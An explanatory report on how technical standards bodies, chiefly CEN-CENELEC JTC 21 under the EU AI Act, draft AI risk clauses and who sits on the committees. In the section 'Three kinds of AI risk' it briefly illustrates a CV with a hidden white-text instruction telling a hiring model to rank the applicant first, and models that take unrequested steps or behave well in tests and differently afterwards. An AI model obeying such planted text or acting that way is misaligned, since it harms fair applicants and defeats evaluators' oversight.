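# Who judges AI risk in technical standards bodies: IETF, ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC

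## How does a technical standard come to say anything about AI risk?

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, measuring or managing something. Standards cover paper sizes, the strength of concrete and the format of an email, and over the past decade standards committees have begun to write them for artificial intelligence. Some of these AI standards contain risk clauses, which specify the harms a company must identify, assess, reduce or disclose.

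The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols computers use to exchange data over the internet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) grew out of the telephone industry and now also works on digital security. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It writes the standards that support the European Union's AI Act. None of these bodies is a public authority or can order a company to follow what it publishes.

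### Why companies follow voluntary documents

The oldest reason to follow a technical standard is interoperability. If a company's mail server departs from the IETF's mail protocol, its messages will not arrive. Companies seldom follow risk clauses for this reason, because a system with an undetected hazard still connects to other systems.

Contracts and certificates give a standard more force. A hospital group buying diagnostic software can require ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on how an organisation should manage its AI, in its tender, and a supplier that wants the contract then has little choice but to comply. Auditors also certify companies against that standard, and a customer may accept the certificate instead of making its own inquiries.

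In the EU, standards also have legal effect. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that since 1985 many EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request. The Commission cites the standards it approves in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows a cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities and courts presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority must show that the product does not comply.

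Using the standard remains voluntary even then. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide to the European process with later updates, points out that a company may interpret the law itself, with the help of lawyers or an industry guide. It then has no presumption of conformity and must make its own case that it complies. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so an error in a risk clause matters much more after citation. If the clause overlooks a serious hazard, every provider that follows it is still presumed to comply until somebody proves otherwise.

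Citation also changes a standard's legal status. In a 2024 judgment on access to standards, the EU's Court of Justice treated cited harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The European Commission accepts this for cited standards but holds that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The public's right to see a risk clause is therefore strongest after the standard has been cited, when the clause is hardest to change.

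### How the four bodies reach agreement

The bodies differ in whom they admit and in how they decide that a text is finished.

| Body | Who may take part | Who holds the pen | How the body declares agreement | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual; there is no formal membership | Authors or editors, under a working group's chairs | Chairs judge "rough consensus" without a vote; a steering group then approves the text | None of its own; products that ignore it may fail to work with others |
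| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate; liaison organisations may comment | A project editor in a working group, under a convenor | National bodies vote, one vote each: two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | None of its own; force comes from contracts, certificates and laws that refer to it |
| ETSI | Member organisations, among them companies, public authorities and universities | A rapporteur in a technical committee | Consensus of members, or a weighted vote if that fails; national standards organisations vote on European Standards | Voluntary, unless the Commission requested the standard and cites it |
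| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate; European groups for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers | An editor in a working group, under a convenor | Consensus of experts on the draft, then a weighted vote of national bodies | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites the standard |

These rules determine how someone can challenge a bad risk clause. At the IETF, anyone can join a mailing list and object the same day. The chairs must ensure that the group addresses the objection, though it need not be accepted, and one sound technical argument can in principle outweigh many supporters of the clause. In SC 42 and JTC 21, an objector must usually first join a national committee, which Pouget and colleagues note typically charges a fee, and then persuade it to adopt the objection as the country's position. ETSI lets companies participate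 directly rather than through their country. An academic acting alone can therefore object much more easily at the IETF than at the other bodies.

Formal links called liaisons soften this a little by letting other committees and organisations see drafts and comment on them, usually without a vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted more than 80 liaisons for SC 42 by November 2024, many of them with other standards committees. ETSI reported for 2025 that it gives national standards organisations access to all its drafts.

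### One risk clause on the European route

The AI Act sets its most detailed product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Article 8 also requires them to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Union (2012) asked for precise legal requirements in its basic regulation on standardisation, so that standards bodies would not misinterpret them, but the word "acceptable" leaves those bodies a great deal to decide.

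Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could add to it by specifying who must find the risk acceptable, naming techniques for estimating the remaining risk, describing when to consult the people affected, or giving a checklist of known hazards. They doubt that it could set numerical limits. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience and a laboratory test. High-risk AI covers too many different uses, most of them too new, for such a limit. The standard will probably have to prescribe a process in which experts exercise judgement, so the quality of the outcome will depend on the people who apply the clause as well as those who wrote it.

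Suppose a draft standard allows a provider to accept the remaining risk when the system's error rate, averaged over everyone it assesses, stays below a limit. This clause would have a familiar fault, because a low average can hide a very high error rate among a small group, such as applicants with a disability.

The European Commission drafts a standardisation request, consults the standards bodies and stakeholders, and needs the support of member state representatives. It made its first request for the AI Act in May 2023. The current one, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), dates from June 2025 and covers ten subjects, starting with risk management. It requires CEN and CENELEC to cover every element of Article 9 of the Act and to understand risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

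The request can steer the drafters well or badly before any clause exists. Commission lawyers, national officials, the standards bodies and the stakeholder groups consulted are the people in a position to notice. Two passages in the request matter later. One requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, and a critic of the averaging clause can cite it. The other defines the state of the art as what practitioners accept as good practice, and adds that this need not include the latest research if it is still experimental. That rule is sensible for a document that thousands of companies must apply, but it means the standard may not cover a newly discovered way for AI systems to fail until a later edition.

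Experts from the national bodies write the **working-group draft**. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them but ask them, through a code of conduct, to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when this conflicts with an employer's or a national interest. A draft moves on when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. They may not reveal working drafts or the details of discussions, so an outside statistician who would see the problem with the averaging clause at once cannot read it. The only people who could catch it are the experts present, the stakeholder observers, and the Commission officials who attend as counsellors but write nothing.

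Drafters usually start from an existing text. European committees prefer to build on ISO and IEC standards, partly because world trade rules discourage regional standards that obstruct imports. In doing so, they can also adopt the concept of risk in those standards. The European Commission considered basing the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act on ISO/IEC 42001, but rejected it because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the system. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation using that definition may think chiefly of its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. The mismatch arose because the experts had written ISO/IEC 42001 for a different purpose, not because they had made a technical mistake.

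**Comments and public enquiry.** The complete draft then goes to the national bodies. Each has a mirror committee, which follows the European work and decides the country's comments and vote. Anyone may also read the draft and comment during this period. More people can take part at this stage than at any other, and it is when a disability organisation, an equality body or an academic is most likely to notice the averaging clause. To do so, they have to know that the enquiry is under way and find one sentence in a long technical document.

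The working group decides what to do with each comment. Countries often ask for opposite changes, and the experts may look for a compromise or reject a comment, at the risk of a "no" from that country later. Pouget and colleagues write that the group may also drop material that has proved too controversial. A correct objection could therefore lead the group to delete the averaging clause without writing a better one. Annex Z, the table that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act, would then have to show the gap, and the presumption of conformity would not cover the missing part.

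National bodies then vote to accept or reject the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* sets separate approval criteria for standards requested by the Commission, and *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts the voting period to four weeks. A country can still vote "no" because the working group ignored its comment on averages. A country that votes "yes" may propose only minor edits, so the vote can block a bad clause but can do little to fix it. Under a shortened procedure that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, some AI standards can skip this vote if the enquiry vote is favourable.

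**Publication, assessment and citation.** CEN and CENELEC publish the approved standard, usually for sale through the national bodies. The standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, which the Commission does only if the text fulfils its request and matches the Act. Commission officials are the last people who can notice the fault before the clause takes legal effect. However, the Commission considers the technical content the standards bodies' business so long as the text meets the law's requirements. An official could therefore refuse the averaging clause for failing to protect people as Article 9 demands, but not merely because they believe researchers have a better method.

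Under one criterion on the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard might call for a cross-disciplinary team to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Such a clause may be the most honest answer to a problem without numerical limits, but it fits poorly with the criterion because it is a requirement about people. The criterion cannot apply in the same way to a standard on quality management, which is entirely about the organisation.

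After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A market surveillance authority can also try to show that a particular system breaks the law despite following the standard. Both remedies are likely to come late, perhaps after rejected applicants have begun to complain.

### When the standards start to matter

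One AI Act standard has completed this route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the July 2026 publication of EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider must run. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that the other requested standards were still in development that month, including the one on risk management, where a clause on acceptable risk belongs. CEN and CENELEC had already missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025.

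These delays helped to change the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, names late standards among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
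| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline, the end of 2030, for AI components of certain large EU information systems.

The new dates give the committees less time than they appear to. Pouget and colleagues assumed that providers should ideally have a finished standard about a year before the rules apply. By that measure, the remaining standards for Annex III systems are due in December 2026. Unless the Commission extends its request, which expires on 28 February 2027, the committees will run out of time well before providers have to comply. That pressure gives drafters good reason to keep a difficult risk clause general or leave it out.

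### Three kinds of AI risk

So far "risk" has meant harm to people affected by an AI system. Standards committees use the word for at least two other things, and experts on one kind of risk are often beginners in another. A recruitment tool that runs on a large language model can illustrate all of them.

A job applicant might attack an AI system by hiding an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the model to rank them first. Poisoning training data and stealing a model are also attacks. Each involves an adversary, and security engineers have long experience in thinking about adversaries.

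The same tool might rank people lower because illness or childcare interrupted their careers. This is harm to people's health or rights from a deployed system. It can happen when nobody has attacked the tool and it works as designed, so a security test would not detect it. Recognising it requires knowledge of employment law, the labour market and how repeated rejection affects a person's life.

Lastly, the model itself may have dangerous capabilities or tendencies. If the company lets it send email to arrange interviews, it may take steps nobody asked for, or behave well during tests and differently afterwards. The underlying model may also be able to find weaknesses in software or help make a weapon, whatever product a company has built on it. AI safety researchers study these risks. Their methods, such as trying to draw out abilities a model does not normally show, are recent and change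 quickly.

These categories overlap, since an attack can cause discrimination and a capable model can carry out an attack, but they are still useful for reading the European Commission's request. The request covers attacks separately, under cybersecurity, and addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout. Dangerous capabilities fit poorly because the Commission ties the standards to risks that arise from the design of high-risk systems in view of their *intended purpose*, and these capabilities are often unintended.

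The Act deals with such capabilities mainly through its separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that others build products on. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Three senses of competence

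The claim that a committee lacks competence in AI risk can refer to three problems, each with a different remedy: its members do not know how AI systems fail, they do not know what harm a failure causes, or the members who do know cannot settle the text.

A hypothetical working group is drafting a clause on software that sorts patients in hospital emergency departments by urgency. A machine-learning engineer in the group knows that such a model can become unreliable, without any warning sign, when patients differ from those in its training data, but does not know which errors are deadly. The engineer proposes a limit on the overall error rate. An emergency nurse knows that this is the wrong measure, because it treats ranking a sprained ankle too high, which wastes a doctor's time, the same as ranking a case of sepsis too low, which can kill the patient within hours. But the nurse cannot say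 when the model will rank urgent cases too low, and attends for a patients' organisation that may comment but not vote. The convenor, who chairs the group and understands neither the model nor the illness, decides that the discussion has gone on long enough and that the group has reached consensus on the engineer's limit.

This group needs a procedure that obliges the convenor to deal with the nurse's objection before closing the discussion, and adding a second engineer would not help. If the nurse chaired a different group in which nobody understood the model, that group would need to recruit an engineer. Readers could not tell the two groups apart from a list of members and their professions, because the list leaves out who had the authority to settle the text.

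## Who writes the European standards for the AI Act?

JTC 21 does not publish even a list of that kind. Outsiders can learn how the committee divides its work and who leads some of its groups, but the two available counts of its members support opposite conclusions.

### Five working groups

Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, runs the secretariat. A 2024 organisation chart by two of its consultants, Hilding and Fischer, shows Sebastian Hallensleben of Germany as chair and Patrick Bezombes of France as vice-chair. CEN-CENELEC lists five working groups (WGs) under them. WG 1 advises on strategy and coordinates the others. WG 2, on "operational aspects", writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act. WG 3 covers engineering, including datasets, bias and computer vision. WG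 4, on foundational and societal aspects, writes a "trustworthiness framework" covering topics such as transparency and human oversight. WG 5 handles cybersecurity.

This division spreads the expertise that a single clause may need across several groups. A limit on the average error rate could appear in WG 2 as a test of acceptable risk, in WG 3 as a measure of bias or in WG 4 as a measure of accuracy. An expert on discrimination would have to follow all three groups to be sure of finding it. WG 1 has set up a forum to look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) issues with a task group of the committee.

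Small Business Standards (SBS), an EU-funded association that represents small firms, convenes WG 2, according to the European Commission. SBS has no vote on the finished standards, but its convenor decides when the experts on risk management have reached consensus. Large technology companies therefore do not chair the group that writes the central risk clauses. SBS also has an interest in the outcome, because many small firms sell AI systems and would bear the cost of a demanding clause.

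CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* lists what the committee wants from its experts: technical and societal expertise, knowledge of processes, and knowledge of fields such as health and energy. It also lists the ability to write, followed by one exclamation mark, and the ability to build consensus, followed by two. The emphasis on consensus fits the workload. In late 2025, WG 2 was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider how the editors had dealt with comments on the risk management draft. Experts who understand how a model fails must also be able to settle such objections to finish a standard.

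### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published its own count of JTC21 members in *Bias baked in*. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as members, and arrived at 143 names. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the list. Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society organisations. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

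The committee's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, sent its own questionnaire to participants in March 2025. The Commission cites the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 146 answers from 195 eligible members and observers, and notes that the task group cannot guarantee the sample is representative.

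These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because they describe different people. A LinkedIn search finds people who advertise their committee work, and consultants and corporate standards managers have more reason to do so than civil servants. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume such a bias, but it could not confirm every name and reports no test for the bias. The questionnaire is incomplete because 49 of the 195 people did not answer it. If the Commission's "more than half" means 74 of the 146 respondents, the true share among all 195 could be anywhere from 38% to 63%.

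How consultants are classified may matter more. Corporate Europe Observatory counted all 24 as industry because they do not have to disclose their clients, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". Excluding people from companies and consultancies leaves 65 people, or 45% of the LinkedIn list. Adding seven of the consultants to that group would make it a majority, provided that the 29 people outside the four published categories do not work for industry.

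"Civil society" can also be interpreted broadly. In its account of the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, ETUC counts SBS among the civil society participants, although SBS represents businesses. If respondents to the questionnaire used the term the same way, some commercial interests were counted as public ones.

Time may explain part of the difference. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory around the turn of 2025 that industry was still the majority, and it cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman a year later. Many people joined in between or shortly before. The JTC 21 secretariat reported that many of the experts joining were new to drafting standards, in a set of slides for national officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The committee's balance could have shifted within months, but nobody has published figures that would show whether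 it did.

The size of the committee is uncertain. The task group counted 195 eligible participants, the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and CEN-CENELEC's website gives a figure of over 300. The totals probably depend on whether they include observers, inactive members and people registered in several groups. The total would be much larger, and could pass a thousand, if it included the national mirror committees. CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, and Corporate Europe Observatory found 89 people on the British committee and 52 on the Dutch one.

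A short table would mostly answer the question of who writes the standards. For each working group, it would list the number of experts by employer, with consultants sorted by who pays for their time on the committee. It would also list attendance, the number of comments each category submitted and the number the group accepted. All of this could be published without naming anyone.

### From membership to drafting

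Attendance and accepted comments matter because most members write very little. An anonymous official active in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write. This is one person's estimate for one country, but it is consistent with how much time the meetings take. In the first ten weeks of 2026, WG 3 held a three-day workshop in Delft on bias and datasets, and WG 2 scheduled five days in London on quality management, on top of the regular online meetings. Experts usually pay for their own travel. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar in January, ETUC argued that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part.

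Participants who arrive with a text also have an advantage in drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal AI policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it is for the company to comply. A charity or a university department rarely has such a document. Engineers who have run a risk process also know things about it that outsiders do not, so the company's text may be the best one available, though the hazards it covers will be those the company has had reason to look for.

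A large company with offices in many countries can join many national bodies and repeat its view in several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also said, on the record, that experts from different countries defended the comments of their common employer. ETUC told the January seminar that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members.

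The national committees cast the votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry supplies more than half of the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society accounts for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, not a personal one, but can influence how the committee reaches that position and how firmly the delegation defends it.

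One long dispute suggests that companies do not always get their way. According to an expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21, US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management system. They had numbers on their side, and a Microsoft employee who had edited the text in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for the item. But the Commission found the international text unsuitable and would have refused to cite it, so JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, the European consumer body for standardisation, with contributing from the start.

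The companies lost the argument over ISO/IEC 42001, but it delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because they prefer to settle standards internationally. No document supports that suspicion, and an honest disagreement about two badly matched texts would also have taken time.

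### Why outsiders cannot check

Resolving the rival counts would require knowing who employs the members. CEN and CENELEC keep the membership list on an online platform, but according to the Commission, it gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. An employee of a chip maker and a researcher from a safety charity can therefore both appear as "France". In August 2025, Commission officials answered a request for experts' affiliations by saying that they held no documents containing them. The Commission's claim about the majority thus relies on how respondents described themselves, and it has no records to check their answers against.

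The European Commission (2025) cited personal data protection and copyright as its reasons for keeping the list and the minutes from the public. It added that anyone interested can join a national body and ask to take part. People who join this way use the same platform, which still lacks the same column. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents took nine months.

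Committee members must follow CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding them to reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants. The Commission's longer quotation shows that the rule applies only when somebody uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and the person concerned has not consented. On that wording, the code protects frank discussion much as the rules of many private seminars do, and it need not prevent a member from saying that a certain company sits on the committee. In practice, members seem to read it more broadly. The non-profit participant believed that the rules forbade any discussion of who is on the committee.

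Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants declare their clients, in line with the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replies that turning law into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry experience, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argues that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider.

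The argument is a good one against excluding industry, because people who build and test AI systems have much of the available knowledge of how those systems fail, and a committee without them would write requirements that nobody could carry out. But disclosure would not exclude them, since a provider's employee could declare the employer and go on drafting, as medical researchers do when they list their funding in papers. On the question of publication, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that these private bodies set their own rules. The European Ombudsman sided with more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

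Industry experience also mainly provides knowledge of how systems fail. The task group asked participants how familiar they were with the AI Act and with health, safety and fundamental rights, so the committee has some evidence, though self-assessed, of what its members know. The task group has put a summary on the committee's website, while the Commission refers to the restricted platform for the results.

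### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025 the committee was badly late, and those involved gave different reasons. The secretariat told national officials that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time and that many experts were new to drafting. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be right, since a group can have many members and still lack people who can write a testable requirement on bias. The December 2025 newsletter carried an appeal for more contributions to the draft on datasets, which fits the Commission's explanation.

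On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the whole standards programme, froze new projects that the Commission had not requested. Between 14 and 16 October they asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". This decision was more contentious, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes it as exceptional and temporary. The same package introduced the option of skipping the final vote after a favourable enquiry.

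The fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. In these drafts, a committee has to decide how much unfairness or error is too much, so a smaller group would be making some of the most disputed judgements.

Members objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC on 23 October to restore the consensus process and criticised the use of "handpicked experts". CMS reports that committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. These objections deserve weight because they came from people leading the delayed projects, who had more to gain than most from a quicker finish, although they were also defending their own control over the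 drafts.

CEN and CENELEC answered that they had consulted their institutional partners and the European groups for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They said the working groups would still see each draft and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. According to the ETUC newsletter of November 2025, the chair of JTC 21 then prepared a plan with the convenors and project leaders to address the experts' concerns.

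The defence is weakest on what happens to comments. When a standard skips the final vote, CEN and CENELEC will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. If a disability organisation objected to the averaging clause at the enquiry and the national bodies approved the draft anyway, its comment could not improve the first edition, which the Commission may cite and companies will follow.

The boards' choice of experts also matters for competence. Picking experts who are already active saves months of explanation and favours people who know the drafts, but it also favours those whose employers pay for their time. A specialist in disability discrimination who comments twice a year would be unlikely to qualify, even if the bias standard needed that knowledge.

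On 14 October 2025, WG 2 agreed unanimously on the text of the quality management standard, the first AI Act standard to reach an enquiry, but the national bodies rejected it in the enquiry that closed in January 2026. The draft fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represent, and it attracted 1,288 comments. The rejection ruled out the shortcut. The editor proposed an answer to every comment, the working group scheduled its five days in London for the disputed ones, and the national bodies voted again. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the national bodies approved the text.

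### What has been published

By December 2026, EN 18286 was still the only requested standard known to have been published. The most recent detailed list, which comes from Luxembourg's standards office, is Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026). It counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published documents include technical reports and EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The other main standards for the AI Act were all still drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN", and remained so in October.

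| Standard | Group | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | WG 2 | Published July 2026 and cited in October |
| prEN 18228, risk management | WG 2 | Text finished December 2025; still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | WG 2 | New start by the editorial team in late 2025; still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283, bias | WG 3 | Revised after the Delft workshop; still a draft in July 2026 |
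| prEN 18284, datasets | WG 3 | Revised after the Delft workshop; still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970, logging | WG 3, with SC 42 | Enquiry closed February 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18229, trustworthiness framework | WG 4 | Two parts in February 2026, three by July, all drafts |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | WG 5 | Extensive redraft after Commission criticism in late 2025; still a draft in July 2026 |

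In February, the trustworthiness framework had one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part, and accuracy and robustness no longer appeared among the main drafts on the Luxembourg list. The list covers only selected projects, so the work on accuracy and robustness may continue under another number.

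The risk management draft has got further than most. DIN, Germany's national standards body, offers a May 2026 edition of it (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), which suggests that the text had reached the public enquiry by then. To get it that far, WG 2 had set aside earlier contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks. It planned to take these up in 2026 as a separate project, and the "check list" for AI risk management on the Luxembourg list is probably the result. The committee plans to issue the check list as a technical report, which informs readers but contains no requirements, so a provider could comply fully with the risk management standard without consulting it.

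## How do the European drafters handle risks to fundamental rights?

Because the checklist will be only advisory, providers will look for their duties in the risk management standard. That standard has to cover fundamental rights as well as injuries, because the AI Act protects both. The EU lists these rights in a charter, and they include privacy, education and freedom from discrimination. Product safety committees have dealt with burns and electric shocks for decades, but few people have ever written a technical standard about unfair treatment. Most IT specialists on JTC 21 had never written a harmonised standard on any subject.

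Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2025), reports what 16 of the committee's experts think of the task.

### Sixteen interviews

Mélanie Gornet joined AFNOR, France's national standards body, in January 2023 and began attending meetings of WG 4, the group on societal aspects, that June. She and a colleague, Hélène Herman, interviewed the experts between April and October 2024. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reported the results before the thesis did, so the two texts describe the same study.

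Gornet and Herman used WG 4's list of 218 registered members to see what kinds of people take part, and then chose a sample to cover them. The sample included university researchers, consumer representatives, public officials, and staff of research institutes, small firms and large technology companies. Six people had a background in computer science and five in standardisation procedures. The other five came from law, philosophy or social science, or represented an interest group. The conversations lasted between thirty minutes and three hours, and Gornet and Herman promised anonymity.

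Ten of the 16 interviewees had registered through AFNOR, and the French delegation is unusually varied, with ethicists and lawyers among its members. Gornet and Herman also deliberately balanced the three backgrounds, so the sample cannot show how common each one is on the committee. Gornet suspects that many interviewees used the interview to promote their own position. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the arguments inside JTC 21, but not of how many members hold each view. They also took place more than a year before the working group finished its risk management draft.

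### What the experts said about rights

One industry expert told Gornet and Herman that people in IT believe ethics cannot be standardised because it is not "tangible". The expert expected the committee to produce something fairly general and leave out the detail. Another interviewee remembered that many members were worried when JTC 21 first discussed standards on ethics. Critics called the subject "too normative" and said a standard could not decide what is right or wrong.

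A consumer representative also had doubts, but for a different reason. This expert thought that only laws passed by a parliament should determine people's rights, though a standard could still describe the conditions under which using an AI system respects those rights. The expert admitted that writing such a standard is harder than writing safety requirements for other products.

Industry experts wanted companies to set their own thresholds, while civil society experts wanted companies to explain their choices so that others could examine them. Both positions lead to similar texts, which require a company to make a decision and document it. The computer scientists, mostly from universities, disagreed with both groups. They wanted as much technical detail as possible, because companies can use a vague definition as a loophole.

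Many interviewees also doubted that they or their colleagues were the right people for the work. One said of drafting general requirements, "this is not our job". Another had led work on a standard and thought somebody more competent should have done it. National bodies are so short of volunteers that they accept almost anyone. One academic had met people who joined a group on language processing to learn what the term meant. Some interviewees complained that civil society members knew too little about the technology and slowed the negotiations.

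Drafting a clause on discrimination requires both a computer scientist and an equality lawyer. Some interviewees enjoyed discussions between disciplines, but others found them tedious.

### Paid teams and unpaid individuals

Experts from large companies usually work in teams. One described colleagues who work full-time on standardisation, cover several fields and ask the company's specialists when they need technical detail. Other companies send an engineer to the one standard that matters most to them. Many also have a senior manager who decides which projects deserve attention and how the company's experts should act.

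Academics mostly work alone. Their universities rarely pay for the time, and the available EU-backed grants are small and uncertain. Standards don't name their authors, so they add nothing to an academic's list of publications. One academic felt the work was putting their career at risk. Some interviewees spent up to 11 hours a week in meetings of JTC 21 and SC 42, and sometimes followed two meetings at once on two computers. The head of a small firm put in about 300 hours a year.

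Trade unions and consumer groups can get funding for staff, but not enough to follow every project. They concentrate on the projects that matter most for rights, including risk management, conformity assessment and the trustworthiness framework. One of their experts described the strategy as "contribute, contribute, contribute".

These differences matter because JTC 21 works by consensus, which one interviewee defined as a "lack of a sustained opposition". People who can keep objecting therefore have an advantage. Another interviewee said someone could spend three hours on a single paragraph until the other experts gave up and left. A company can pay an employee to do that, while a lecturer in discrimination law has to fit the meetings around teaching. Industry experts replied that large companies bring knowledge and resources that nobody else has, and some interviewees from outside industry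 agreed. The study has no data on whose comments the groups accepted, so it cannot show how often people prevailed by persisting when others had a better argument.

The Commission's deadlines also drew people away from work on rights. JTC 21 had begun separate work on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights, but one expert said members were less inclined to join groups doing such work because the requested standards took so much time.

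### Why the texts stay general

Gornet concludes that standards bodies are "playing it safe". To avoid difficult value choices, they write general requirements that risk repeating ethics charters and the law. Gornet divides AI standards into those that set out how an organisation should run its processes, those that give definitions and methods, and those that set a minimum result. At the time of the study, Gornet could not find any AI standards of the last kind.

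The interviews support this conclusion but also suggest other causes of vagueness. Like Pouget and colleagues, the experts pointed out that one text had to cover many different uses and that the technology was new. Several interviewees also accused large companies of deliberately keeping standards vague. A drafter could write the same vague sentence to avoid a value choice, to protect an employer or because they lack context, so a reader cannot tell from the vagueness what caused it.

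The cause affects which remedy would work. Gornet recommends separate standards for particular sectors, which would give the drafters the context they lack and probably help a great deal with technical requirements. But a committee writing only about recruitment would still have to decide how much unequal treatment to allow, and its members might be just as reluctant to do so.

### A profitable tool that discriminates

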